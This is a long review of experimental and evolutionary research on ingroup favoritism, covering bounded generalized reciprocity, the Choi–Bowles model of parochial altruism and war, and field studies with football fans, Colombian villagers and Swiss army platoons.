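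Yamagishi and Mifune (2008), in *Does Shared Group Membership Promote Altruism?*, therefore used the dictator game, where the recipient makes no decisions. They formed minimal groups, gave each dictator a recipient from inside or outside the dictator's group, and varied whether the recipient knew the dictator's group. Simpson's model predicts favoritism in both conditions, because a dictator has nothing to fear in either. But dictators favored insiders only when the recipient knew the dictator's group.

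This result is stronger evidence against a pure preference for insiders than the prisoner's dilemma result, because a dictator doesn't need to predict anyone's choice. It also means the theory has to rely heavily on habit. Even under common knowledge, the recipient learned only the dictator's group and not who the dictator was, so no dictator could lose any real standing in either condition. The theory must therefore assume that people worry about their reputation when another member knows they share a group, even if nobody can trace the choice to them.

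### Evidence that standing is what people protect

Simpson found that second movers in a prisoner's dilemma favored insiders even after seeing their partner cooperate, when they could no longer be exploited. But the players in that experiment knew each other's groups. Horita and Yamagishi (2010), in *The Adaptive Basis of Reciprocity Within Groups*, paired 89 second movers with a first mover who had cooperated fully, and varied whether the first mover knew the second mover's group. Favoritism appeared only when the first mover knew. This answers Simpson's argument fairly directly, since his result can be explained without a preference for insiders as such.

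If people are protecting their standing, a hint that someone is watching might restore favoritism even when the recipient doesn't know the giver's group. Mifune and colleagues tested this with 84 students, who each divided 900 yen, about 8 dollars, with a recipient whose group they knew but who didn't know theirs. Their computer screens showed a drawing of a kabuki actor's eyes, taken from a crime-prevention poster. With an insider, 64 percent chose an even split, compared with 43 percent with an outsider. In a second experiment with 142 students, the researchers randomly showed some the eyes and others a picture of a green field. Students favored insiders only when they saw the eyes.

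The results are in the predicted direction but not very robust. In the first experiment, the difference was significant for even splits but not across the three options students had. In the second, the eyes raised the share of students who gave insiders at least half but did not significantly change the average gift to insiders.

Mifune and Yamagishi (2015) studied 92 people who weren't students in *A test of the correlation between ingroup favoritism and fear of negative evaluation*. These participants also favored insiders only under common knowledge, and those who were more afraid of what others would think of them showed more favoritism. The correlation doesn't establish that this fear caused the favoritism, but a theory based purely on affection for insiders wouldn't predict the link.

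### When outsiders' opinions matter too

People may care about their reputation among outsiders as well as members of their own group. Hirotaka Imada, a social psychologist, has explored the possibility that publicity makes people more generous to both, while identification with the group separately makes them favor insiders. Publicity would then leave the gap between giving to insiders and giving to outsiders roughly unchanged, whereas bounded generalized reciprocity predicts that publicity widens it.

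The experiment with the green field supports the bounded version, since the eyes did not significantly increase gifts to outsiders. But the eyes belonged to no identified person, and Mifune and colleagues say they can't tell whether participants took them for the eyes of insiders. The audience probably matters a great deal, because the theory implies that people should guard their reputation with anyone whose help they may need. They should therefore be generous to outsiders too if outsiders will hear about it and could repay them. Publicity would then raise cooperation toward both groups when the groups depend on each other, and mainly within the group when they don't.

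There is some evidence that dependence between groups works this way. Rabbie's participants favored outsiders when their money came from outsiders. *Prosociality as a foundation for intergroup conflict* (De Dreu, Fariña and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments in which Antonia Misch, Markus Paulus and Yarrow Dunham reduced the bias of children and adults in the United States and Germany toward their own minimal group by leading them to expect that they would cooperate with members of the other group. So a minimal group may matter to people largely because they assume they'll be working with its members.

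Experience can also create such expectations. Durrheim and colleagues cite a study by Angela Dorrough and coauthors in which members of real groups played 20 prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner. They showed no favoritism in the first round, but it grew over later rounds, along with their expectation that members of their own group would cooperate.

The theory also implies that outsiders should fare no worse than strangers whose group is unknown, because both fall outside the pool of exchange. Imagawa and colleagues measured this in a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating pays if the partner cooperates too. Each player chose between a safe 100 yen and an option that paid 200 yen if the partner also chose it and nothing otherwise. A player who cares only about money should take the risk whenever the partner is more than 50 percent likely to do so. The 287 participants made the choice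 for an insider, an outsider and an unlabeled stranger, and then guessed what each partner would choose:

| Partner | Participants who cooperated | Participants who expected cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | 78% | 81% |
| Unlabeled stranger | 71% | 71% |
| Outsider | 66% | 67% |

Participants who expected more from insiders than from outsiders were much more likely to favor insiders in the stag hunt. Participants also divided money with each kind of partner, as a measure of how much they cared about them, and differences on that measure did not predict favoritism in the stag hunt. This supports the idea that group labels change what people expect. But expectations are bound to matter in the stag hunt, because it rewards correct guesses about the partner. Participants also made their guesses after choosing, so some may have adjusted their guesses to fit their choices.

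The lower figures for outsiders don't fit the theory. Imagawa and colleagues say no existing theory explains them and that they may be due to chance. But Chen and Li also found that participants treated outsiders worse than a control group treated unlabeled partners.

### A habit of guarding one's reputation, or a preference?

Critics can accept most of these results and still doubt that the theory differs much from the view it is supposed to replace. If people help insiders automatically, without hoping to gain in the game at hand, they may experience this simply as wanting to treat insiders well, and it seems odd to say that they "expect" a return. Weights like Chen and Li's would look the same under either view.

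The best reply is that a preference for insiders' welfare depends on who gets the money, while a habit of guarding one's standing depends on whether others can recognize the giver as a member. Jin and Yamagishi kept the recipients the same but changed whether others could recognize the giver as a member, and favoritism went away. The two views also differ on insiders who can neither repay a favor nor damage anyone's reputation (humans might be in that position toward a powerful AI). If people are only protecting their standing, they should stop favoring such insiders once they clearly see that those insiders can't affect it.

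The reply leaves open the possibility that people care specifically about those who recognize them as fellow members, much as friendship has to be mutual. Favoritism based on that preference would also disappear when the recipient doesn't know the giver's group, so the founding experiments can't distinguish it from favoritism based on a concern for reputation.

Yamagishi and Mifune's 2009 experiment raises a more concrete problem. They had 133 first-year students play six prisoner's dilemmas in all-male or all-female sessions. In each game, players decided how much of 100 yen to give a partner, who received double the amount. They also said how much they expected from the partner. These are the gaps between insiders and outsiders, as effect sizes *d*:

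| | Men, both know | Men, only the giver knows | Women, both know | Women, only the giver knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from the partner | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Gave to the partner | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.00 |

The women behaved just as the theory predicts. The men stopped expecting anything extra from insiders under one-sided knowledge but went on giving them more. They weren't being spiteful, because they gave outsiders about as much as they gave partners whose group they didn't know. Yamagishi and Mifune suggest that men were signaling solidarity with a coalition of other men. But the partner didn't know that the giver was a member, so it is unclear who was supposed to receive the signal. A plain preference for insiders explains these men at least as well. (Whether the difference between the sexes is real is another matter. Gaertner and Insko found nearly the reverse,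 with women the ones whose favoritism didn't depend on a possible return.)

Favoritism in real groups is even harder for the theory to explain. Makimura and Yamagishi (2003), in *Ongoing group interaction, ingroup favoritism, and reward allocation*, repeated the experiment by Karp and colleagues with groups whose members interacted. This time, people favored insiders even when their own rewards didn't depend on those insiders, and Makimura and Yamagishi concluded that neither their own theory nor social identity theory fitted the results. Mifune and colleagues accept that minimal groups are poorly suited to studying the effects of a shared history. They use them to isolate the response to group cues from friendships, grudges and debts.

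Group identity and the expectation of mutual help may be impossible to separate completely, even in minimal groups. Durrheim and colleagues cite work by Michael Platow and coauthors showing that sorting people into groups is enough to make them feel dependent on one another. An experimenter who adds a label to test the effect of identity therefore also adds an expectation of mutual help. Removing that expectation, as Karp and colleagues did, may weaken people's sense that they belong to a group.

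## The view that generosity inside and hostility outside evolved together

People might favor insiders when dividing money because they care about them or because they expect returns from them. The evolutionary account concerns how people came to have such motives, so it could be true alongside either explanation. It also claims that generosity toward insiders and hostility toward outsiders spread together because groups with both traits won their wars.

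Charles Darwin had the basic idea in 1871. But someone who risks death for the group will on average leave fewer children than a neighbor who stays at home, so such bravery should die out within each group even if it helps the group as a whole. Hostile people are also at a disadvantage, because they miss out on trade, alliances and help in bad years. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, argued that each trait could have helped the other evolve, because hostility led to wars and altruists were willing to fight in them.

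This view depends on prehistory having been very violent. Its proponents infer from ethnographic and archaeological records that fighting between groups may have caused about ten times as large a share of deaths among early humans as among 20th-century Europeans. If so, a group's ability to win fights mattered a great deal to its members.

Research on chimpanzees gives this view some further support. *Intergroup conflict*, the introduction to a collection of research on many species, describes evidence that chimpanzees who groom each other and share food before meeting a neighboring group form stronger bonds, and that these bonds help them act together in the violence that follows. Kindness within a group would then make the group better at fighting. But *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* notes that researchers disagree about how much conflict contributed to human cooperation, and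 that some give more weight to raising children or finding food together.

### Four types of agent

Choi and Bowles built a model with two inherited traits. Altruists pay a cost $c$ to produce a benefit $b$, which all $n$ members of their group share equally. Parochials are hostile to other groups and gain nothing from peaceful contact with them, while tolerant agents gain $g$ from each tolerant member of the group they meet. Combining the traits gives four types:

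| Type | Pays for the shared benefit | Gains from peaceful contact | Fights in wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant nonaltruist | No | Yes | No |
| Tolerant altruist | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parochial nonaltruist | No | No | No |
| Parochial altruist | Yes | No | Yes |

In the main simulation, $c$ is 0.01, $b$ is 0.02, $g$ is 0.001 and $n$ is 26. An altruist gives up 0.01 and gets back 0.02/26, or about 0.0008, so each contribution leaves the altruist about 0.009 worse off even though the group as a whole gains 0.01. A parochial agent forgoes up to 26 × 0.001 = 0.026 whenever the other group is tolerant and the meeting is peaceful. Parochial altruists take both losses and may also die in battle.

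Choi and Bowles (2007), in *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, list the rules for war. Each generation, every group meets another. If $f_i^T$ and $f_j^T$ are the tolerant shares of the two groups, the meeting is hostile with probability

$h_{ij} = 1 - f_i^T f_j^T$

A hostile meeting becomes a war with probability $|\Delta|$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists, so evenly matched groups rarely fight. The group with more fighters wins with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}|\Delta|$, and otherwise the war is a draw. Each fighter on either side dies with probability 0.14. If one side loses, the winners kill each of its surviving members with probability $2.5|\Delta|$, and the winners' offspring take the empty places.

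Suppose one group is 60 percent parochial altruists and 30 percent tolerant members, while another is 30 percent parochial altruists and 60 percent tolerant members. A meeting between them is hostile with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.82, and a hostile meeting leads to war with probability 0.3, so the groups go to war in about a quarter of their meetings. The stronger group wins 65 percent of these wars. When it wins, about 8 percent of its members and about three quarters of the weaker group die. If the gap in fighters were 40 percentage points or more, everyone in the losing group would die.

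After the fighting, agents collect their payoffs and have children in proportion to them. A child inherits each trait separately, from either parent, so the inheritance rules don't link altruism to parochialism. A quarter of the new generation then moves to another group.

Altruism and parochialism each do badly alone. Tolerant altruists sacrifice for their group every generation but never conquer anyone, and because group size is fixed, their group can't grow simply by prospering. Parochial nonaltruists disrupt peaceful contact with other groups but won't fight, so their hostility gains their group nothing.

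Parochial altruists can take over a neighbor's territory, even though each of them would expect to have more children by switching to another type. Evenly matched groups avoid war, so most wars are between a group with many fighters and a group with few. The group with many fighters usually wins, and its children, who often inherit both generosity toward insiders and hostility toward outsiders, replace the losers. Each fighter's sacrifice therefore mostly benefits other parochial altruists, which is why their type spreads.

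### Two stable states

Choi and Bowles started 20 groups with only tolerant nonaltruists and ran the simulation for 50,000 generations. The population spent most of its time near one of two states:

| | Peaceful state | Warlike state |
|---|---|---|
| Altruists | about 15% | about 85% |
| Parochials | about 15% | about 85% |
| Parochial altruists | 4% | about 67% |
| Hostile meetings between groups | 24% | about 75% |

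The population could switch from the peaceful state to the warlike one in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years, and it could also switch back. The main result is that altruism was common only when hostility was common too.

This result depends on small groups and limited migration. Larger groups or more migration make groups more alike, which leads to fewer wars and fewer parochial altruists. Defeat also has to be deadly, because parochial altruists become more common as the winners kill more of the losers. The exact costs and benefits of altruism matter much less.

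In the model's warlike state, war killed 3.6 percent of the population per generation. Choi and Bowles cite an estimate for early humans more than three times as high, so the model's death rate isn't implausible if that estimate is roughly right.

The simulation also excludes, by design, other ways for altruism to spread. Generous groups couldn't grow in peacetime or send out more migrants than selfish ones. This isolates the effect of war, but it means the simulation can't show that human altruism needed war. If raising children together also benefited generous groups, altruism might have spread without any hostility.

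Choi and Bowles say that nobody has found genes for either trait. They claim only that a genetic predisposition to war, if there is one, could have evolved together with altruism in this way.

### Separating help from harm

If the two traits do come as a pair, people who make sacrifices for their group should often be willing to hurt outsiders as well. The intergroup prisoner's dilemma can't test this, because it mixes help with harm. In 2008, Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv introduced the maximizing-difference game to separate the two. Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, used a version with the following payoffs in euros, for two groups of three:

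| Choice | Chooser | Each of the two other insiders | Each of the three outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the money | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Help the ingroup only | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Help the ingroup and harm the outgroup | 20 | 20 | −20 |

Either kind of help costs the chooser 20 and leaves the chooser's group 20 better off overall. If all six players choose harmless help, each ends up with 60. If all six choose harmful help, each gains 60 from their own side's choices and loses 60 from the other side's, so everyone ends up with nothing. Harmful help gives insiders nothing extra, so a player who understands the game should choose it only to make outsiders worse off or to put the ingroup further ahead.

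In the 2008 experiment, players who could help their own group only by harming the other group contributed about 30 percent of their money. When players could also help without harming, harmful contributions fell to about 6 percent, while total contributions rose. Across this experiment and a repeated version from 2012, players with both options kept roughly half of their money and gave nearly all the rest to the harmless pool. Some groups in the repeated version first played several rounds in which they could help only by harming, but this artificial history of conflict didn't make them much more aggressive.

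Players passed up a free chance to widen their group's lead, which is evidence against a general appetite for harming outsiders and also fits poorly with social identity theory. But these groups existed only in the laboratory, and it might take a real enemy to trigger an evolved hostility.

### When people harm outsiders

Weisel and Böhm recruited 395 fans of four German football clubs. They matched each group of three with other fans of the same club, an ordinary competitor or a historic rival. The fans were both more generous to their own side and more destructive than the laboratory players had been. When they could help their own side with or without harming the other group, 56 percent chose the harmless option and 23 percent chose the harmful one.

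The destructive choices don't seem to have come from hatred of a rival club, however. Fans harmed historic rivals no more readily than they harmed other fans of their own club. Perhaps just facing another group in a game made some of them competitive. (The stakes were also rather hypothetical, because only six participants, drawn at random, received any money.)

Rivalry had a clear effect when fans could merely withhold help. In another version of the game, a contributor could give 20 euros to each of the six players, including themselves, or only to each of the three in their own group, at the same personal cost. Overall, 35 percent of fans excluded the other group, but 60 percent did so when that group supported a historic rival.

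A second experiment, with 1,550 students who supported mainstream German parties, gave similar results. Students withheld help from supporters of an opposing mainstream party more often than from supporters of their own, but they weren't significantly more likely to harm them. When the other group supported the National Democratic Party, a far-right party that the students saw as morally opposed to their own, about half of contributors chose help that harmed the other group. In the other version, 85 percent of contributors withheld help that would have cost them nothing.

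So people do sometimes pay to help their side in a way that needlessly hurts outsiders. But morally condemning a far-right party differs from being hostile to strangers as such, and may be more like punishing people for what they have done. Choi and Bowles's parochial agents, by contrast, are hostile to every other group, whatever its members believe.

Participants in *Do we harm others even if we don't need to?* behaved more as the evolutionary account predicts. According to Rusch and colleagues, they chose to benefit their own group by harming a defenseless outgroup, even though they could have gained the same benefit without harming anyone. But in *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict*, people were less willing to harm an outgroup if they had previously had the chance to help it.

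### When cooperation can include everyone

In all these games, groups can't cooperate with each other, as real groups usually can. Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues (2018) added this option in *Parochial cooperation in nested intergroup dilemmas is reduced when it harms out-groups*. Two teams of four made up a collective of eight. For every euro a player gave up, they could provide 50 cents to each of the four members of their own team or 25 cents to each of the eight people in the collective. Both options produced two euros in total.

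In the first experiment, 65 percent of the 101 participants invested more in their own team than in the collective, and 20 percent did the reverse. Some participants may have favored their team to keep more of their money, because a contributor got back 50 cents from the team pool and only 25 from the collective one.

In a second version of the game, investing in the team also took money from the other team. Average investment in the team pool fell from 3.72 to 2.75 units out of ten, and a second experiment with 174 people found a similar drop. Investment should have become more attractive if people want their group to be ahead, or evolved to seek an advantage over rivals. The drop came from participants who had shown concern for others in a separate task, while more selfish participants invested about the same in both versions.

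The third experiment offered every option at once. On average, 169 participants divided ten euros like this:

| Use of the money | Average amount in euros |
|---|---|
| Kept | 4.04 |
| Helped own team without harming the other | 2.94 |
| Helped everyone | 2.11 |
| Helped own team and harmed the other | 0.91 |

For some participants, a euro spent on everyone produced 3.20 euros in total rather than two, yet they spent just as much on their own team as the other participants did. They therefore favored their team even when this meant giving up a larger total gain, but most of them avoided doing harm.

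Aaldering and colleagues take this as support for bounded generalized reciprocity, because people who expected their teammates to invest in the team also invested more in it themselves. A defender of the evolutionary account could reply that the other team posed no threat. In the model, groups that fail to fight may lose everything, whereas a student in a laboratory can safely help the other team.

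### Do altruism and parochialism rise together?

In Choi and Bowles's model, agents inherit generosity and hostility separately, so the most generous individuals need not be the most hostile. The model also implies that both traits should be more common where conflict is common. Comparing individuals therefore tests something different from comparing populations.

Among individuals, the link between generosity to insiders and hostility to outsiders looks weak or even reversed. Böhm and colleagues measured generosity to insiders separately from bias between the two groups. Among German students, football fans and American party supporters, people who were more generous to insiders tended to treat the two groups more equally, with correlations of roughly 0.5. The two measures were uncorrelated among the Nyangatom. Rusch and colleagues also describe a study by Philip Corr and coauthors in which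 people's general concern for others didn't predict how much they favored insiders.

However, both preferences helped predict who would join a conflict. Fans who were generous to insiders and partial to them contributed the most to the pool that harmed the rival club, and American party supporters behaved similarly. This fits the model's assumption that parochial altruists do the fighting. But the two preferences explained only about 12 percent of the differences among fans and about 4 percent among Americans.

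Böhm and colleagues studied Nyangatom who lived near hostile neighbors and others who lived several days' walk away. In the border area, 54 percent reported recent involvement in violence, compared with 16 percent in the interior. People at the border were more generous to fellow Nyangatom (*d* = 0.40), as the model predicts, but not measurably more biased against the enemy (*d* = 0.07). Nearly everyone in both places was mildly biased, so perhaps the whole society felt equally at war. The Americans, who made choices about a high-conflict and a low-conflict pair of groups, showed the opposite pattern. They were slightly more biased in the high-conflict pair but no more generous to insiders. Altruism and parochialism can evidently change separately, and the original model doesn't allow for bias that varies with the outgroup.

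### Help and animosity in two Colombian communities

Anthropologists tested whether help and animosity follow ethnic lines in two rural Colombian communities, one on the coast and one inland, where Afrocolombians and Indigenous Emberá people live close together. They showed 230 adults photographs of nearly everyone in their community and had each participant play three games with real money. Participants could divide a sum among themselves and their neighbors, take or leave a coin placed on each photograph, and pay 1,000 pesos to make someone lose 4,000.

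In both places, Afrocolombians and Emberá gave more to their own ethnic group, even after the researchers accounted for wealth, hunger, marriage ties and kinship. How much they paid to hurt someone did not depend on that person's ethnic group in either place. Most participants paid nothing to hurt others, and the average spent was only 16 percent of the money on the coast and 9 percent inland.

In the taking game, both inland groups took more from outsiders than from their own members. On the coast, the Emberá did too, but Afrocolombians left at least as many coins for the Emberá as for each other. Interviews suggested that perceptions of need partly explained the difference. People in both communities thought that those who needed money less should lose it first, and on the coast everyone agreed that the Emberá were poorer. Inland, many Afrocolombians wrongly thought that their Emberá neighbors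 were as well off as a more prosperous Emberá community nearby. Inland Emberá often said they took coins from people who had refused to help them.

So the same two ethnic groups behaved differently depending on who they thought was in need. With only two communities, the researchers couldn't rule out other causes, such as Afrocolombians being a large majority in the coastal district but a minority in the inland one. The communities also weren't at war with each other, and Choi and Bowles would expect little hostility in peacetime. But people clearly favored their own group when giving, without any matching wish to hurt outsiders, so favoritism doesn't need hostility to sustain it from day to day.

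### Criticisms and replies

Rusch and colleagues accept that the model is logically consistent, but think the evidence for its assumptions about early warfare is mixed. They question how often groups fought, how brutal the fighting was and what the fighters stood to gain or lose. Choi and Bowles can reply to the first two doubts that the warlike state in their model requires less than a third of the deaths in the estimate they cite. This leaves a fair margin for error, but the size of that margin depends on how accurate the estimate is.

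The doubt about what fighters stood to gain is harder to answer, because in the model a fighter is equally ready to attack a weak neighbor and to resist a strong one. Someone who would die defending their village may not want to raid another, and defense doesn't require hostility toward people who leave the village alone. If early fighters were mostly defenders, war could have favored altruism without favoring hostility to outsiders in general.

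Another criticism is that conflict doesn't always make people kinder to their own side. According to Rusch and colleagues, Silva and Mace measured charitable giving in Northern Ireland before, during and after sectarian violence for *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation*. During the violence, people gave less to neutral institutions, to the other side's institutions and even to their own. Northern Ireland may be an exception, since Böhm and colleagues consider it fairly well established that exposure to conflict increases generosity toward insiders.

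We might also expect an evolved disposition to show most clearly when people act without thinking. Carsten De Dreu and coauthors found that mentally tired participants became more parochial. Aaldering and colleagues, including De Dreu, later found no such effect in two experiments. Böhm (2016) also writes in *Intuitive Participation in Aggressive Intergroup Conflict* that studies meant to support the theory have had mixed results.

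According to Böhm and colleagues, most scholars now consider the genetic version of the model implausible. The cultural version, in which people's preferences change within a lifetime or over a few generations, avoids many of the objections about prehistory. Choi and Bowles themselves say that applying the model to people today would require adding cultural learning, because teaching and experience can redirect or override parochialism. In an interview in Conner's *With Love Comes War* (2008), Bowles also rejected the idea that a warlike past makes future wars inevitable.

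The experiments on harmless help raise a further problem for the cultural version. A group that teaches its members to fight for one another doesn't have to teach them to dislike outsiders, as long as they will accept harming outsiders when that is the only way to help the group. Many people do accept this. In Weisel and Böhm's experiment, 58 percent of the football fans still contributed when they could help their group only by harming outsiders. Such people could fight a war much as Choi and Bowles describe, and then divide money in an anonymous game without taking any from anyone.

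## Whether favoritism remains when no return is possible

The caring view predicts favoritism even in a dictator game where only one player knows the other's group, while the expectation view predicts none. Yamagishi and his colleagues mostly found support for the expectation view, but their experiments were small. Larger and more varied studies have had less consistent results.

### The pooled experiments

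Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014), in *In-group favoritism in cooperation*, combined the results of experiments in which people could pay a cost to help an insider or an outsider. People helped insiders more, with an overall effect size *d* of 0.32. The effect was less than half as large where the players didn't depend on each other as where they did:

| Experiments | *d* | Chance that a random choice about an insider is more generous than one about an outsider |
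|---|---|---|
| All | 0.32 | 59% |
| No mutual dependence, as in dictator games | 0.19 | 55% |
| Mutual dependence, as in prisoner's dilemmas | 0.42 | 62% |

The last column expresses *d* as a probability, assuming that generosity follows a bell curve. Without favoritism, that probability would be 50 percent. If gifts out of ten dollars have a standard deviation of two dollars, a *d* of 0.19 amounts to a difference of 38 cents.

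Neither caring about insiders nor expecting a return from them seems enough to explain these figures. Dictators favor insiders even though no recipient can repay them, but caring alone would not easily explain why the effect rises from 0.19 to 0.42 when players depend on each other. If 0.19 is the part due to caring and the rest is due to expectations, caring accounts for a little under half of the total. This split is only a rough guide, because the two figures come from different experiments. Some of the 0.19 may also come from the habit Yamagishi describes.

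Balliet and colleagues also found that favoritism was stronger under common knowledge of membership than under one-sided knowledge, and stronger when players moved at the same time than when they moved in turn. Both results fit the expectation view. A player who moves second has already seen what the partner did, and so has less need to guess how insiders behave. But the first result shows only that favoritism is weaker without common knowledge, while Yamagishi claimed that it disappears.

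The meta-analysis also supports the idea that people treat insiders better than they otherwise would, rather than treating outsiders worse. Chen and Li's control group and the stag hunt by Imagawa and colleagues suggested instead that people treat outsiders worse. Imagawa and colleagues note, however, that researchers have seldom observed people cooperating less with outsiders than with strangers whose group is unknown.

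### Dictators and proposers

If mutual dependence strengthens favoritism, proposers in an ultimatum game should show more of it than dictators, because the responder can reject their offer. Vyas, Diaz-Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *The ingroup bias in dictator- and ultimatum games*, published this prediction before collecting their data. They sorted 795 online participants, all living in countries that use the euro, into two groups by their taste in paintings. Each participant then divided ten euros with an insider, an outsider and a stranger of unknown group, once as a dictator and once as a proposer. These are the average amounts they gave or offered, in euros:

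| Recipient | Dictator game | Ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | 3.96 | 4.79 |
| Outsider | 3.48 | 4.63 |
| Stranger of unknown group | 3.51 | 4.62 |

The prediction failed. Dictators gave insiders 48 cents more than outsiders, while proposers in the ultimatum game offered insiders only 17 cents more. The proposers' gap was smaller partly because their offers were close to an even split and varied less, but it was also smaller relative to that variation (a *d* of roughly 0.15, against 0.27 for the dictators).

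Stagnaro, Dunham and Rand (2018) had predicted this pattern for two studies with 3,546 participants. They argued that a proposer who fears rejection has a selfish reason to be fair to everyone, including outsiders, which should reduce the bias.

This doesn't really contradict the meta-analysis. In a prisoner's dilemma, expecting more from insiders makes people more willing to cooperate with them. In an ultimatum game, a proposer who thinks insiders are forgiving expects to be able to offer them less without being rejected. Insiders were slightly more forgiving: participants would accept as little as 3.16 euros on average from their own group and 3.31 from the other. Mutual dependence makes expectations about insiders matter, but it does not by itself strengthen favoritism, because whether those expectations favor generosity depends on the game.

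Vyas and colleagues also proposed that each view might be right about different people. People who care about others would favor insiders out of attachment, especially if they were conservative, while selfish people would favor insiders when it might benefit them. The data didn't support this. Selfish participants raised their offers more sharply when recipients could reject them, but about equally for insiders and outsiders.

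The dictators' 48 cents are also hard to explain with a different belief-based account. Van Lange and Bergmann (2026) argue in *Human cooperation is strong among individuals but fragile between groups* that an intuitive mistrust of outsiders motivates ingroup favoritism. That may be true where an outsider could exploit you, but a recipient cannot exploit a dictator. Vyas and colleagues describe a study of 17 nationalities by Romano and coauthors in which trustees, who face no such risk either, still showed a clear ingroup bias when they returned money.

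A defender of the expectation view can still attribute this result to habit, because Vyas and colleagues told participants that insiders and outsiders would know their group, and this is the cue that is supposed to trigger the habit.

### When the recipient can't recognize a fellow member

Hiding the giver's group removes that cue. Kajiwara, Myowa and Mifune (2022) did this with 176 Kyoto University students in *Trait Negative Reputational Concerns Among In-Group Members and In-Group Favoritism in Minimal Groups*. Mifune had worked with Yamagishi on several of the experiments in which favoritism disappeared. The students imagined receiving 300 yen and decided how much to give a partner, who would get double the amount. Each student chose for an insider and an outsider, both when the partner knew the student's group (common knowledge) and when the partner did not (one-sided knowledge).

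Favoritism shrank from a *d* of 0.67 to 0.41 when the partner didn't know the student's group. Kajiwara and colleagues say bounded generalized reciprocity can't explain the remaining favoritism, but suggest that social identity or a preference for insiders might.

The result calls for some caution because the students received a fixed fee whatever they chose, so generosity cost them nothing, and making all the choices in succession may have encouraged them to treat the partners differently. But both features were also present under common knowledge. If the students showed favoritism only because it seemed expected, it's unclear why they showed less of it when the partner lacked that knowledge.

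Kajiwara and colleagues also measured how much each student feared a bad reputation. Students with a stronger fear favored insiders slightly more under common knowledge, with correlations of 0.15 to 0.17. Under one-sided knowledge the correlations were nearly the same, at 0.13 and 0.14, but no longer statistically significant. The researchers estimate that they would have needed about 350 participants to detect a real difference. So the study gives little support to the idea that people worry about their reputation only when someone can recognize them.

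According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (2026), studies have consistently supported the claim that people expect more from insiders, but the evidence that people favor insiders to manage their own reputation is mixed. Higher expectations don't seem to account for all favoritism, however. In *Cooperation and crossed categorization in a minimal group context*, Imada, Ito and colleagues (2024) gave people two minimal-group memberships, so that a partner could share both, one or neither. People cooperated most with partners who shared both and least with those who shared neither, and expected cooperation explained only part of this difference.

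Sample size may explain some of the conflict with the founding experiments. If dictators still favor insiders by 0.19 under one-sided knowledge, and each dictator faces only one recipient, an experimenter would need roughly 870 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the favoritism. Showing that an effect of this size is present under common knowledge and absent under one-sided knowledge would take about 3,500. Experiments in which each person decides about both an insider and an outsider need fewer. The founding experiments typically had around a hundred participants. With samples that small, favoritism that seemed to vanish may often have just become too small to detect.

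### Giving insiders what they expect

Dictators don't have to predict what recipients will do, but they may still consider what recipients expect. If ingroup members expect more from each other, a dictator who hates to disappoint people will give them more, even if the dictator cares no more about their earnings than about outsiders' and hopes for nothing in return. Economists call this motive guilt aversion.

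Di Bartolomeo, Papa and Pelloni (2025), in *Beyond Colors*, used a dictator game to test whether favoritism remains when no return is possible. They recruited 384 students in Rome, both Italian citizens and non-citizens. A dictator could keep 14 tokens and leave the recipient with nothing, or take 10 and let a die decide whether the recipient got 12 (five chances in six) or nothing. The generous option therefore cost the dictator 4 tokens, or two euros, and gave the recipient 10 tokens on average. A recipient who got nothing couldn't tell whether the dictator's choice or the die roll was the reason.

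Before the game, pairs of students exchanged short messages. The researchers then secretly gave half of the recipients a new dictator, who could read the messages but hadn't taken part in the conversation. Because the recipients didn't know about the switch, the researchers could vary the dictator's group and the pair's history without changing what the recipients expected.

Students tended to favor their own group, and international students did so more strongly. Talking to a partner beforehand didn't reduce this bias, but it disappeared when both partners had promised to cooperate. Dictators seemed to keep promises to insiders mainly to avoid letting them down, and promises to outsiders mainly because they wanted to be true to their word. This suggests that favoritism in dictator games comes partly from beliefs about what insiders expect, not entirely from caring about them.

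Italian men and international women significantly favored their own group, but Italian women and international men did not. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues suggest that this is because women respond more to people close to them, men are more attached to the nation, and the international students were more likely to know each other personally. They hadn't registered their hypotheses in advance, and earlier studies of this kind hadn't found such a difference, so this explanation needs a new test.

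### Swiss platoons and arbitrary numbers

The Swiss army randomly assigns new officers to platoons for four weeks of joint training, during which platoon members spend nearly the whole working day together. In *The Impact of Social Ties on Group Interactions*, Goette, Huffman and Meier (2012) report experiments with 458 of these men in the third week. About half were grouped by platoon, and the rest were grouped arbitrarily by the last digit of their social security number.

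Pairs of men played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each had 20 points and either kept them all or passed them all to the other man, who received double. Each man knew the other's group but not his name. They learned the result by mail at home ten days later, after the army had dissolved the platoons, so nobody could reward or punish a comrade for his choice.

| | Cooperated with an insider | Cooperated with an outsider | Extra cooperation expected among insiders |
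|---|---|---|---|
| Platoons | about 70% | about 50% | about 18 points |
| Same last digit | about 60% | about 50% | about 12 points |

Three weeks of shared training roughly doubled the favoritism. The men treated insiders better after training together, but they treated outsiders the same in both versions. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because the 10-point gap for arbitrary groups was not significant on its own, and neither was the difference between the 20-point and 10-point gaps.

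The gap in the men's expectations is close to the gap in their choices, so expectations could explain nearly all of the favoritism here, including the part that came from living together. But Goette and colleagues asked for the guesses after the men had chosen, and a man who has just cooperated with a comrade may assume that others would do the same. The prisoner's dilemma can't show whether the men's expectations caused their choices or followed from them.

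The punishment arm comes closer to a test where no return is possible. Another 236 men served as third parties to similar pairs. Each had 70 points and could spend up to 10 to punish one player, who lost three points for each point spent. The third parties had nothing to gain, and they didn't need to guess how anyone would behave because they said in advance what they would do for every combination of choices.

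In the arbitrary groups, punishers spent about 1.5 points less on insiders who had kept their points than on outsiders who had done the same, which saved the insider about 4.5 points. Whether the victim was an insider made no difference. In the platoons, men punished selfish comrades as hard as selfish outsiders, but spent about 1.4 points more when the victim was a comrade.

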